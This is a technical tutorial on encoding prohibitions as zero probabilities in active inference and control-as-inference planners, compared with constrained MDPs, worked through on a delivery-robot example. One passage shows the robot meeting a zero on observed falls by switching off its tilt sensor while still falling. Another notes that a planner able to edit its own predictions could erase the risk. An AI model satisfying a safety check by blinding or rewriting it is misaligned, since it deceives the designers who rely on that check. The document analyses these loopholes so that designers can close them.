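# Forbidding Outcomes by Giving Them Zero Prior Probability

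## Background: goals written as probabilities

Planning as inference is a family of methods in which an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) decides what to do by calculating with probabilities. In most planning problems, the designer assigns each situation a number, called a reward, and the agent looks for the actions that collect the most reward. In planning as inference, the designer instead supplies a probability distribution over outcomes, with high probabilities for outcomes the agent should bring about and low ones for those it should avoid. The agent favours actions whose predicted results fit this distribution. Giving an outcome zero probability therefore seems like a simple way to forbid it.

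Two research traditions, active inference and control as inference, write goals as probabilities. Active inference grew out of theoretical neuroscience. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) models an agent that selects its behaviour to bring the states it can reach close to the states it expects in advance to occupy. Control as inference belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents on reward. Their mathematics overlaps heavily, but they put the goal in different parts of the model.

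### Predicting what a policy will do

A state is everything about the world at one moment that matters to the task, such as a robot's position and remaining charge. An outcome is what the agent observes. If its sensors are perfect, the outcome is the same as the state. Otherwise, the agent has to infer the state from the outcomes.

A policy is a plan of action, but active inference and reinforcement learning define the term differently, as Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) warn in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. In discrete active inference, a policy is a fixed sequence of actions. In reinforcement learning, it is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action, which, unlike a fixed sequence, can respond to what happens along the way. The difference disappears when there is only one decision to make.

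To judge a policy, the agent first predicts its results. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, describe this prediction in two steps. The agent's transition model gives the probability of each next state under the action, and its observation model gives the probability of each outcome in each of those states. Summing over the states gives the predicted outcome distribution, Q(o|π), the probability of outcome o if the agent follows policy π. Q is the agent's own estimate, so if the transition model is wrong, Q is wrong too, and no later step corrects it.

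### The preference distribution

The goal is written as a second distribution over the same outcomes, called the preference distribution P*. For example, a designer who wants a heating controller to keep a room warm might set P*(warm) = 0.9 and P*(cold) = 0.1. These are the probabilities the designer would like the outcomes to have, not a forecast of the temperature, and they must add up to one. Some papers define P* over states instead of outcomes, and the symbol varies (Da Costa and colleagues write C).

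The logarithm of P*(o) is the log-preference of the outcome. With natural logarithms, warm has a log-preference of −0.105 and cold one of −2.303. For discrete outcomes a log-preference can never rise above zero, because no probability exceeds one. (A probability density over a continuous quantity can exceed one, so there the sign carries no such guarantee.)

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) says that the question of how to choose P* has received hardly any attention. It tests agents in a grid of nine squares with the goal in the far corner. Some agents had "hard" preferences, which put nearly all the probability on one square, and others had "soft" preferences, which spread it according to distance from the goal. Some agents also had a separate target for every time step. With these intermediate targets, all ten agents with hard preferences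 reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards, while agents with soft preferences were slower and less reliable. Without the intermediate targets, soft preferences did marginally better. Even the hard preferences gave the other squares a probability slightly above zero, so the experiment did not test the effect of forbidding an outcome.

### From predictions to a choice

An active inference agent ranks policies by expected free energy, G(π), and lower is better. In the form that Sweeney and colleagues use, it has two parts:

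G(π) = risk + ambiguity

Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about the outcome even if the agent knew the state, averaged over the states the policy is likely to reach. This term penalises policies that lead to places where the sensors reveal little. Torresan and colleagues also subtract terms for what the agent expects to learn about its own model. None of these terms contains P*, so a prohibition written into P* can act only through the risk term.

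Risk is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the predicted outcomes to the preferred ones:

KL[Q(o|π) ‖ P*(o)] = Σ Q(o|π) × [log Q(o|π) − log P*(o)], with the sum over all outcomes o

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because it weights each outcome by its probability under Q. An outcome that is likely under Q but unlikely under P* adds a lot to the sum, while one that the policy cannot produce adds nothing, because zero times any logarithm counts as zero by convention.

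Multiplying out the bracket shows that risk is the average log-preference with its sign reversed, minus the entropy, or spread, of the predicted outcomes. The entropy term can change which policy ranks first, as three policies for the heating controller show. The last column is used in the next step.

| Policy | Q(warm) | Q(cold) | Average log-preference | Risk | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
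| Always heat | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.105 | 0.105 | 0.36 |
| Heat most of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.325 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Heat at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.204 | 0.511 | 0.24 |

Constant heating has the highest average log-preference, but the policy that leaves the room cold a tenth of the time has the lowest risk, because it reproduces P* exactly. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) draw the same general distinction in *Active inference*. An agent that maximises reward tries to spend all its time in the best state, while one that matches a distribution visits states in proportion to their preferred probability. Under the risk term, a designer who gives an outcome a probability of 0.1 to discourage it is therefore setting the agent a target of producing it a tenth of the time.

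The agent then turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

P(π) = exp(−γG(π)) / Σ exp(−γG(π′)), with the sum over all policies π′

The precision γ sets how strongly the agent favours policies with better scores. The table uses γ = 1 and treats ambiguity as zero. At γ = 10, the three probabilities become roughly 0.74 for heating most of the time, 0.26 for constant heating and less than 0.005 for heating at random. Sweeney and colleagues also weight each policy by a prior habit before the softmax. However large γ is, a policy with a finite score keeps a positive probability, and only an infinite G makes it exactly zero. In the standard scheme, for each possible action, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the policies that begin with it. It then takes the action with the largest total rather than drawing a policy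 at random from these probabilities.

### The same idea in reinforcement learning

Control as inference reaches a similar place by another road. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, starts from an ordinary model of states and actions, which has no notion of a goal in it, and adds a yes-or-no variable at each time step that records whether the step was "optimal". The probability of a yes is the optimality likelihood:

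p(optimal | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The reward must be at most zero, since otherwise the exponential would exceed one and could not be a probability. Levine notes that any rewards with an upper bound can meet this requirement, because the designer can subtract the maximum from all of them and obtain an equivalent problem. A reward of 0 gives a likelihood of 1, and a reward of −2.303 gives 0.1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the same construction with the reward divided by a temperature τ, which acts as an inverse precision.

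The agent now assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions would explain this. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a whole trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is proportional to its probability under the world's dynamics multiplied by the exponential of its total reward. When each action has only one possible result, the trajectory with the highest reward is also the most probable, and planning reduces to finding it. When results are partly random, exact conditioning and the variational approximation that Levine recommends can give different policies. This difference matters a great deal once some outcome has probability zero.

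The word "optimal" should not be taken too literally. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) treats the exponential form as an approximation and objects that it does not amount to valid inference about which actions the best policy would take. As a result, the agents can explore poorly. For someone writing a constraint, the optimality likelihood is best read as a way of encoding reward. The designer stipulates any zero in it, regardless of what the true best policy would do.

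Optimality likelihoods also differ from P* in structure. According to *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020), control as inference attaches extra variables for value to an otherwise neutral model of the world, while active inference builds value into the model itself. Optimality likelihoods are therefore separate yes-or-no probabilities, one for each state and action, and they don't have to sum to a fixed total, so all of them could equal 1. Preferences must sum to one, so a designer who lowers P* for one outcome has to raise it for another.

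### Why a log probability works as a reward

The link between the two languages is a short derivation, which Da Costa and colleagues give for states. Suppose that a designer already has a reward R(s) and builds the preference distribution from it by exponentiating and normalising:

P*(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Z

Z is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one, and β is a positive number that sets how sharply P* favours high rewards. Physicists know this as a Boltzmann distribution. Taking logarithms gives

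log P*(s) = βR(s) − log Z

The log-preference is the reward multiplied by β and shifted by log Z, which is the same for every state and so doesn't affect comparisons between them. Preferences can also be converted into rewards. With β = 1, the heating controller's nine-to-one preference for warm over cold is equivalent to a reward gap of log 9, or about 2.2.

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) proves that the equivalence also holds for averages, so expected reward equals the average log-preference up to a scale factor and a constant, whatever distribution the average uses. An agent that ranks policies by average log-preference alone (the expected-log objective) therefore ranks them exactly as a reward maximiser would. With the full risk term, the entropy credit can change this ranking, as it did for the heating controller. Da Costa and colleagues show that as β grows without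 limit, the credit's influence shrinks until it only breaks ties, so the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. Their result for how the standard scheme chooses actions covers only decisions one step ahead, and longer horizons need a recursive version of the method.

In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) treat expected free energy as a negative value function, where a value function is the total future reward that reinforcement learning algorithms estimate. They define each step's reward as the log-preference plus a term for information gained, so existing reinforcement learning software can train the agent.

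### The logarithm of zero

As a probability shrinks, its logarithm falls without limit, though slowly. The natural logarithm of one in a thousand is about −6.9, and that of one in ten billion is about −23. The logarithm of zero has no finite value and is usually set to minus infinity. If the logarithm is treated as a reward, this is a penalty that no finite gain can offset. Likewise, in control as inference, a reward of minus infinity gives an optimality likelihood of exactly zero. The effect looks stronger still over several time steps, because when a trajectory's preference is the product of the preferences for its states, a single zero makes the whole product zero.

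The standard derivations don't cover a designer who assigns zero probability to one outcome and ordinary preferences to the rest. Da Costa and colleagues define rewards as finite, and the exponential of a finite number is always positive, so their P* has no zeros at any finite β. In the limit of infinite β, every state with less than the maximum reward gets a zero, even the second best. Sweeney and colleagues assume that preferences are above zero, which keeps every log-preference finite.

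Setting P* = 0 for an outcome may not rule it out, even though the penalty is infinite. The penalty acts only through whatever objective the agent computes, using predictions from a model that may be wrong and software that may be unable to represent infinity. Engineers who need a guarantee more often state the constraint separately from the goal, as in constrained Markov decision processes, which cap an expected cost.

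For example, a delivery robot might have to make a single choice between a short route that passes a staircase and a long route that avoids it. The robot can arrive fast, arrive late, or fall down the stairs. Its designer prefers fast deliveries, tolerates late ones, and wants no falls at all.

| | Arrives fast | Arrives late | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference distribution P* | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
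| Predicted outcomes, short route | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Predicted outcomes, long route | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The robot can always tell which of the three outcomes has happened, so ambiguity is zero on both routes. The robot also has no prior habit of taking either route. The 0.01 is its own estimate of the chance of a fall, which may differ from the true chance.

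## Where to write the zero and what each choice forbids

The delivery robot's designer put a zero in P*, on one of the robot's possible observations. The designer could also have put a zero on a hidden state, in the optimality likelihood, or in the prior over actions. A zero on an action removes that action. A zero on an observation or a state works through a prediction, so its effect depends on how the planner uses the predicted probabilities.

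### Zeros on observations and states

A zero on an observation rules out policies that the agent expects to produce that observation. So far this has been the same as ruling out falls, because the robot can always tell when it has fallen. Suppose instead that it detects falls with a tilt sensor that it can switch off, and that with the sensor off, a robot lying at the foot of the stairs registers only as late. If the robot switches the sensor off and takes the short route, its predicted observations are 0.99 fast, 0.01 late and no falls. The risk of this policy is

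0.99 × ln(0.99/0.8) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.2) = 0.181

The long route has a risk of 1.609. Ambiguity is the same for both routes, because each state still produces one definite reading. With γ = 1, the softmax gives the short route with the sensor off a probability of about 0.81 and the long route 0.19, although the robot still falls on one in a hundred short trips. The zero forbids seeing a fall, so the robot can satisfy it by switching off the sensor.

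A noisy sensor causes the opposite problem. If it gives a false alarm once in a thousand trips, even the long route has some probability of producing the forbidden reading, so the zero excludes that route too.

Putting the zero on the state "fallen" closes the loophole, because the agent predicts that state with probability 0.01 on the short route whether the sensor is on or off. Torresan and colleagues define P* over states when the agent observes its state directly, and over observations when it doesn't. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* uses separate preference distributions for states and observations in the same model, so a designer could put a zero in either or both.

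Giving a state zero prior probability makes planning depend on the agent's belief about its current state. After a bump, the robot might assign a one-in-a-million probability to having already fallen. If it also believes it can't get up again, the forbidden state has nonzero probability under every policy, so no policy has a finite score.

Expected free energy adds up the risk at each future step up to the planning horizon, and P* can differ from step to step. If the designer puts the zero only in the last step's distribution, the robot may pass through the forbidden state as long as it doesn't finish there. A fall that would happen after the horizon doesn't count, and horizons can be short. Torresan and colleagues used four steps in their grid experiment.

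The zero must not go in the transition model. A zero there makes falls impossible in the robot's predictions, so the predicted probability of falling on the short route is zero, and the robot takes that route without penalty.

### Zeros on actions

A zero in the optimality likelihood applies to a state and an action together, so it can be narrower than a zero in P*. The designer could forbid the robot from approaching the stairs while it is carrying a parcel but allow it to approach them when it is carrying nothing. To forbid a state entirely, the designer sets the likelihood to zero for every action the robot could take in that state.

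Syed and Bai (2025), in *Approximate constrained stochastic optimal control via parameterized input inference*, give each constraint its own yes-or-no variable and multiply its likelihood by the task's likelihood. The constraint's likelihood is 1 whenever the constraint holds, so it doesn't change the ranking of trajectories that obey it. They give violations a finite penalty, which makes the likelihood small but not zero.

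The prior over actions offers the most direct ban. Reinforcement learning engineers call this an action mask. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, describe the prior over plans, p(u), as the part of the model that constrains which plans the agent may consider. Here u is a fixed sequence of actions. They derive the probability of each plan as

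q(u) ∝ p(u) × exp(−G(u) − C(u))

where G is expected free energy and C is a complexity cost, the KL divergence from the agent's beliefs about the plan's results to its predictive model. If p(u) is zero, so is q(u), however good the plan looks.

A mask doesn't depend on any forecast, so a mistaken forecast can't weaken it. For the same reason, it can't rule out the outcome itself. A robot whose mask removes the staircase route can still fall on a wet floor on the other route, so the designer has to know in advance which actions are dangerous.

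Assigning zero to a plan rules out only that exact sequence of actions. The standard scheme sums probabilities across plans, so the plan's first action can still be selected if other plans that start with it have enough total probability. To rule out an action entirely, the designer needs to assign zero to every plan that contains it.

A designer who knows which states are dangerous, but not which actions, can compute the mask from the transition model. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) does this as part of a method for inferring an expert's constraints from examples of the expert's behaviour. Its model gives an action probability zero if the action is on a banned list, or if its chance of leading directly to a dangerous state x exceeds a threshold ψ(x). A threshold of zero bans every action that has any chance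 of leading directly to x. This removes the delivery robot's short route, because its 0.01 risk is above zero.

An absolute ban of this kind can be very strict when movement is unreliable. McPherson and colleagues tested their method in a grid where each move had a 10% chance of slipping in one of the seven other directions. Any move from a square next to a dangerous one therefore has at least a 1.4% chance of ending in the dangerous square, so a threshold of zero would forbid every move from such squares. Their simulated expert used a threshold of 25%.

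The zero can go in either the action prior or the optimality likelihood, with the same effect. Levine points out that any preference among actions in the prior can be moved into the reward, where a prior of zero becomes a reward of minus infinity. An action banned in the agent's present state gets probability zero either way, under each of the objectives below, because choosing it always breaks the ban, regardless of chance.

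### How a 1% chance of falling affects each score

On the short route, chance does stand between the choice and the fall. The expected-log objective gives the original two routes these scores:

- Short route: 0.99 × ln 0.8 + 0.01 × ln 0 = −∞
- Long route: 1 × ln 0.2 = −1.609

With three outcomes, the entropy credit in the risk term can't exceed ln 3, so it can't offset the infinite penalty from the zero prior, and the short route's risk is infinite. The long route has only one possible outcome and gets no entropy credit, so its risk is ln 5, or 1.609. In the softmax, the short route contributes exp(−∞), which is zero, so the long route gets a probability of exactly 1 at every positive γ. Adding finite terms for ambiguity or expected learning doesn't change this.

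The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives more than zero probability. When the number of outcomes is finite, KL[Q ‖ P*] is finite if and only if the support of Q lies inside the support of P*. If Q gives any probability, even one in a trillion, to an outcome that has zero probability under P*, the divergence is infinite.

Exact conditioning handles the same numbers differently. It reads P*(o) as the probability that outcome o counts as acceptable, supposes that the outcome was acceptable, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which route the robot took. If the robot has no prior habit of taking either route, each route's weight is its overall probability of an acceptable outcome:

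- Short route: 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.792
- Long route: 1 × 0.2 = 0.2

The short route gets a probability of 0.792/0.992, or about 80%, because the zero removes only the 1% of short trips that end in a fall. The other 99% still count toward the route's probability.

The next table shows the probability that each method gives to the short route for different chances of a fall, with γ = 1 for the risk term.

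| Chance of a fall on the short route | Risk term | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One in a trillion | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under exact conditioning, the short route remains the more probable choice until three in four trips along it end in a fall, and its probability reaches zero only when a fall is certain. The two methods agree when each route has only one possible outcome, so a test in a deterministic environment won't reveal which one a planner uses.

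The jump between the first two rows of the risk column violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, for any three outcomes ranked best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst, with a positive chance of each, is exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain. With a log-preference of minus infinity on falling, no such gamble between arriving fast and falling is as good as arriving late. Exact conditioning satisfies the axiom. Under it, a gamble with a 25% chance of arriving fast and a 75% chance of falling is exactly as good as arriving late.

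### The log of an average and the average of a log

Exact conditioning ranks routes by the average of P*, while the expected-log objective ranks them by the average of log P*. P* is 0 for a fall, 0.2 for a late arrival and 0.8 for a fast one. These differences are finite, so under exact conditioning a high enough chance of arriving fast can outweigh a risk of falling. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so under the expected-log objective any route with a nonzero chance of a fall scores minus infinity, however likely it is to arrive fast.

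We can compare the two on one scale by taking the logarithm of the exact-conditioning weight. For the short route, the log of the average is ln 0.792 = −0.233, and the average of the log is −∞. By Jensen's inequality, the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs. A single zero among the values makes the gap infinite, because it makes the average of the logs −∞, while the average of the probabilities stays positive unless every possible outcome has a zero.

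The same arithmetic gives the amount by which exact conditioning penalizes danger. The short route's −0.233 is the sum of ln 0.8, for arriving fast, and ln 0.99, for not falling. A chance f of falling therefore adds a penalty of −ln(1 − f). The penalty is 0.010 at 1% and 1.386 at 75%, and the latter is exactly the difference between the log-preferences for fast and late.

Trying to strengthen the ban by sharpening the preferences makes matters worse. Squaring the preference ratio, so that the robot favours fast over late by 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, leaves the zero unchanged but raises the break-even chance of a fall from 75% to 93.75%.

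Removing the preference for speed helps little. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies the common practice of collecting an agent's attempts, keeping the successful ones and training the agent to imitate them. In one example, two options succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. An agent that starts by choosing evenly and then conditions on success ends up choosing each option with a probability equal to that option's success rate. This raises the agent's own success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1% of the gap to always taking the better option.

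If every outcome except a fall is equally acceptable, the weights are 0.99 for the robot's short route and 1 for the other. The robot then takes the short route with probability 0.497, and its chance of falling drops from 0.5%, if it chose evenly, to 0.4975%. Russo proves that the relative improvement in success equals the squared coefficient of variation of the success rates across actions, which measures how much the choice of action matters. When falls are rare on every route, that number is tiny, so the zero hardly changes what the robot does.

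Russo also proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the chance of success. This gives some reassurance to a designer who defines success as not falling, but it doesn't apply to the robot's original preferences, which mix safety with speed. Under those preferences, the short route gets 80% probability and the chance of a fall rises to about 0.8%, which is worse than choosing evenly.

### Optimism and Levine's fix

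Researchers in control as inference know this behaviour as optimism about chance. Levine finds it in the backup, the rule by which a planner computes the value of an action from the values of the states that might follow. With exact inference, the rule is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state and E averages over the possible next states. (Q here is the value of an action, not a predicted distribution.) One very good possible state dominates the average, even if likelier ones are terrible. A forbidden state has a V of minus infinity and adds exp(−∞) = 0 to the average, so it disappears from the calculation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the resulting optimism an artifact of exact inference.

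This happens because the agent conditions on everything turning out well, which changes its beliefs about luck as well as about its own actions. Given that the robot took the short route and the outcome was acceptable, the probability of a fall is zero. The planner then values the route as if the robot could prevent itself from slipping, with a penalty of only −ln 0.99. Russo similarly points out that successes used for training contain lucky draws as well as good choices, and that an agent that imitates the choices can't reproduce the luck.

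Levine's remedy is to approximate the posterior with a distribution whose dynamics are fixed. The planner may adjust the probabilities of its own actions, but the probability of each next state has to stay as the transition model gives it. The planner then maximises

E[total reward] + expected entropy of the actions

and the backup uses the plain average E[V(s′)]. If the robot takes the short route with any probability above zero, its expected reward is minus infinity, so the best policy gives that route no probability at all. The entropy bonus is finite and can't compensate. Levine recommends the fix because risk-seeking policies can have disastrous results. For a designer who has written a zero, it restores the ban.

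*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* credits a correction to Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. Without it, the planner can settle on favourable results that its actions alone can't bring about. The correction adds the entropy of the agent's actions, given the state, to the quantity that plain inference minimises. This leaves the cross-entropy between predicted and preferred states, which is the negative of the average log-preference. Subtracting the entropy of the next state, given the state and action, gives the risk term.

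The reduction to cross-entropy holds only if the dynamics stay fixed at the model's values, as in Levine's fix. If the planner can also adjust the dynamics, it can believe the fall has zero probability, and the short route's penalty is then −ln 0.792 = 0.233 instead of infinity.

The formula for plan probabilities in Nuijten and colleagues has the same weakness. The beliefs that enter G and C come from an optimisation. If those beliefs stay equal to the model's prediction, C is zero and G is infinite for the short route. But if the optimisation is free to give the fall zero probability, G is −ln 0.8 = 0.223, C is −ln 0.99 = 0.010, and the plan's weight is exp(−0.233) = 0.792. The short route's probability then returns to 80%, even though the formula contains an expected free energy with a zero in its preferences. An implementer should therefore check whether preferences can influence the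 predictions. In the standard scheme they can't, because the agent predicts each policy's results before comparing them with P*.

Inferring policies instead of trajectories can also avoid the problem. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) uses no optimality variables and defines a probability distribution over policies based on their expected return, the average total reward. This averaging over chance happens before a policy's weight is computed, so a policy with any chance of a reward of minus infinity has an expected return of minus infinity. If the weight is the exponential of the expected return, it is exactly zero for such a policy.

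### The order of the arguments in the KL divergence

The risk term puts the predictions first and the preferences second, so the forbidden outcome counts as soon as the policy might produce it. In the reverse order,

KL[P* ‖ Q] = Σ P*(o) × [log P*(o) − log Q(o|π)]

the weight on a fall is P*(fall), which is zero. The term vanishes however often the robot falls.

For example, a route might lead to a fast arrival with probability 0.79, a late one with 0.2 and a fall with 0.01. If Q is this distribution, KL[Q ‖ P*] is infinite because P* gives the fall zero probability. KL[P* ‖ Q] is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.79), or about 0.010, which is close to a perfect match.

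The reverse order has its own infinite penalty, for policies that leave out an outcome that P* includes. Both original routes get an infinite score because the short one never arrives late and the long one never arrives fast. So infinite values in a planner's output don't show that the ban is working.

Levine's approximation minimises the divergence from the policy's trajectories to the posterior, the distribution of trajectories given that every step was optimal. Syed and Bai show that their update for the controller minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, from the posterior to the policy's trajectories. If the likelihood were exactly zero for falls, the posterior would contain no falls, and the update would fit the controller only to trajectories without them.

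Their method repeats this update. Each round raises the log-probability that every step is optimal or leaves it unchanged, and this log-probability is the log of an average. If the delivery robot starts from even odds, one exact round would give the short route a probability of 80%, the second 94% and the third 98%. Like Levine, Syed and Bai use Jensen's inequality, but they choose the approximating distribution that makes it an equality, so all of the optimism remains.

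### Constants and long trajectories

A forbidden outcome stays forbidden if you add the same constant c to every reward, which ordinarily doesn't affect the choice of policy. Minus infinity plus any finite number is still minus infinity, and in the optimality likelihood, adding c multiplies every value by exp(c), so a zero stays zero. The outcome also stays forbidden if you multiply every reward by a positive number.

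Infinite scores also can't rank bad policies. A route with a one-in-a-million chance of a fall and a route with a 90% chance both score minus infinity under the expected-log objective. This doesn't affect the choice if a safe route exists, but when every route carries some risk of a fall, the score gives the agent no reason to take a less dangerous one.

Over several steps, a single zero still gives the whole trajectory zero probability. A delivery with ninety-nine perfect steps and one forbidden step is ruled out, even if it later recovers.

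This holds under every objective, but it rules out the trajectory, not the policy that might produce it. Suppose the short route has a hundred steps beside the staircase, each with a 1% chance of a fall. Any one of those steps is enough for the expected-log objective to exclude the route. Exact conditioning keeps the trajectories in which the robot stays upright throughout, which have a combined probability of 0.99^100, or 0.366. The route's weight is then 0.366 × 0.8 = 0.293, which is still higher than the long route's 0.2, although the robot falls on 63% of trips along the short route.

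What the zero forbids also depends on whether policies can react. Suppose the robot falls only when the landing is wet, which happens on 1% of days, and it can see the water in time to stop. A rule such as "turn back if the landing is wet" never leads to a fall, so it keeps a finite score. A fixed sequence of actions cannot include this condition, so taking the short route has a 1% chance of a fall. The zero therefore excludes that route even on dry days, unless the robot replans after seeing the landing. Nuijten and colleagues found that policies that respond to the state did better than fixed plans in a maze with random transitions, but the agent had no forbidden states to avoid.

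### Turning an infinite cost into a constraint

When the infinite penalty does work, the designer can replace it with an explicit constraint. Power and Berenson (2023), in *Constrained Stein Variational Trajectory Optimization*, do this for robot motion, where the planner searches for a sequence of states and controls with a low cost. They begin with the laws of motion. Their prior over trajectories puts all its probability on motions that obey those laws, so the negative log-probability of any other trajectory is infinite. They delete this infinite term from the objective and add a condition in its place:

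minimise the remaining, finite cost, subject to P(the trajectory obeys the laws of motion) = 1

The same treatment then applies to the task's own requirements, such as staying clear of an obstacle. The two versions agree whenever at least one trajectory has a finite cost, because a planner that minimises the original objective must give zero probability to trajectories with an infinite cost, and the infinite term then contributes nothing.

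For the delivery robot, the conversion gives

minimise the finite part of the risk, subject to Q(fall | π) = 0

Under both the expected-log objective and the risk term, the zero in P* amounts to an almost-sure constraint, a condition that must hold with probability one. Only the long route satisfies it. Exact conditioning does not impose this constraint, because it never assigns an infinite penalty to the 1% chance of a fall.

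The probability in the constraint has to come from the transition model. In Power and Berenson's problems, each control has one definite result, so the only randomness is in the planner's choice among trajectories. When a control can have several possible results, a planner that could edit its own predictions would satisfy the constraint by deleting the fall from those predictions.

A solver may not satisfy a constraint exactly, even when the constraint is written down explicitly. Power and Berenson say that no practical algorithm for their problem can guarantee this, because the constraints can have complicated shapes and a robot has little time to compute. They stop their own algorithm before it converges and measure how far its trajectories violate the constraints. When a robot arm had to turn a wrench, their method succeeded in all 20 trials, a method that used penalties succeeded in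 19, and a standard constrained solver succeeded in 12. Their method also had the smallest violations. It carries out the trajectory with the lowest sum of the cost and a finite multiple of the total violation.

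## Comparing the zero with constrained decision processes and Lagrange multipliers

Replacing the infinite penalty with the condition Q(fall | π) = 0 removes the ban from the preferences. In reinforcement learning, engineers usually write such conditions as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which measures danger separately from reward. The designer then has to state how much danger is acceptable, which can be zero or more.

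### The parts of a CMDP

An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward r(s, a), a distribution over starting states and a discount factor δ. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies whatever happens t steps ahead by δ^t. (Most papers write it γ, which is also the symbol for precision in active inference.) A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with its own budget. For a single cost c(s, a) with budget d, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, state the problem as

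maximise J(π) = E[Σ δ^t r(s_t, a_t)], subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ δ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

Here π is a policy in the reinforcement learning sense, both sums run over all time steps, and E averages over randomness in the world and in the policy. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the framework to Eitan Altman, who set it out in a 1999 book.

The delivery robot makes one decision, so discounting doesn't matter. Its cost is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, which makes J_c(π) the chance of a fall. The log-preferences serve as rewards: −0.223 for arriving fast and −1.609 for arriving late. A fall has a reward of 0, so only the cost penalizes it. Zero is higher than both other rewards, so a robot that ignored the cost would prefer falling to arriving. Giving a fall the same reward as a late arrival would change the multipliers below by little more than 1%. The short route has an expected reward of −0.221 and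 an expected cost of 0.01, while the long route has a reward of −1.609 and no cost.

### Solving for state-action frequencies

If the model is finite and known, a linear programme solves the CMDP exactly. Its unknowns are the state-action frequencies x(s, a), each of which is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a:

x(s, a) = (1 − δ) Σ δ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

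The factor (1 − δ) makes the frequencies add up to one. Reward and cost are both linear in x, so the problem becomes

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to

- Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − δ)d
- Σ_a x(s, a) = (1 − δ)ρ(s) + δ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′), for every state s
- x(s, a) ≥ 0

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The second condition requires all time spent in a state to come from starting there or arriving there. The solver recovers the policy by dividing x(s, a) by the total of x over all actions in s. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that for any policy, even one that remembers its whole history, some policy that looks only at the current state produces the same frequencies.

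The factor (1 − δ) on the budget is worth checking in any implementation, because Kushwaha and colleagues include it in the definition of x but leave it out of the budget condition. The omission makes no difference when the budget is zero, but otherwise, with δ = 0.99, it allows a hundred times the intended cost.

For the robot, the programme has two unknowns, x_short and x_long, which add up to one. The budget condition is 0.01 × x_short ≤ d.

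### A budget of zero

If d = 0, the robot's programme forces x_short to zero. In any CMDP whose cost is never negative, d = 0 requires J_c(π) = 0. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if every number with positive probability is zero, so the agent must incur no cost at any step, with probability one. A zero in P* imposes the same constraint under the expected-log objective, and both formulations rank the policies that satisfy it by the rewards of the outcomes that remain.

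Discounting doesn't weaken the constraint as long as δ is above zero. At δ = 0.9, a fall a hundred steps ahead has a small but positive weight of about 0.000027. Negative costs do weaken the constraint, because they can offset the cost of a fall. If the designer assigns a cost of −0.02 to sounding a warning beep on the short route, the route's expected cost is 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. This satisfies a budget of zero even though the robot falls on one trip in a hundred.

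Kushwaha and colleagues list a related form, the instantaneous constraint, which requires c(s_t, a_t) ≤ d at every step with probability one. Their examples include torque limits on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. With a non-negative cost and d = 0, the instantaneous and cumulative forms forbid the same things. With any positive d they differ, because the instantaneous form caps the cost of each step while the cumulative form caps only an average.

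A zero budget also removes the need for special solution methods. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) show in *Safe Value Functions* that the zero-risk problem is equivalent to an ordinary decision process. If the designer restricts the agent to states from which it can avoid failure forever, and to actions that keep it in those states, an unconstrained planner can find the best policy. That policy can be deterministic, and it doesn't depend on how often the agent starts in each state.

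### A positive budget

Now suppose the designer tolerates one fall in two hundred deliveries, so d = 0.005. Always taking the short route has an expected cost of 0.01, which exceeds d, while always taking the long route leaves the budget unused. The best policy takes each route with probability 1/2, for an expected cost of exactly 0.005 and an average reward of −0.915.

A zero in P* rules out this mixture under the expected-log objective, but such mixtures are normal in CMDPs. The mixing can be modest, though, since according to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* there is an optimal policy whose randomisation over any trajectory is limited by the number of constraints.

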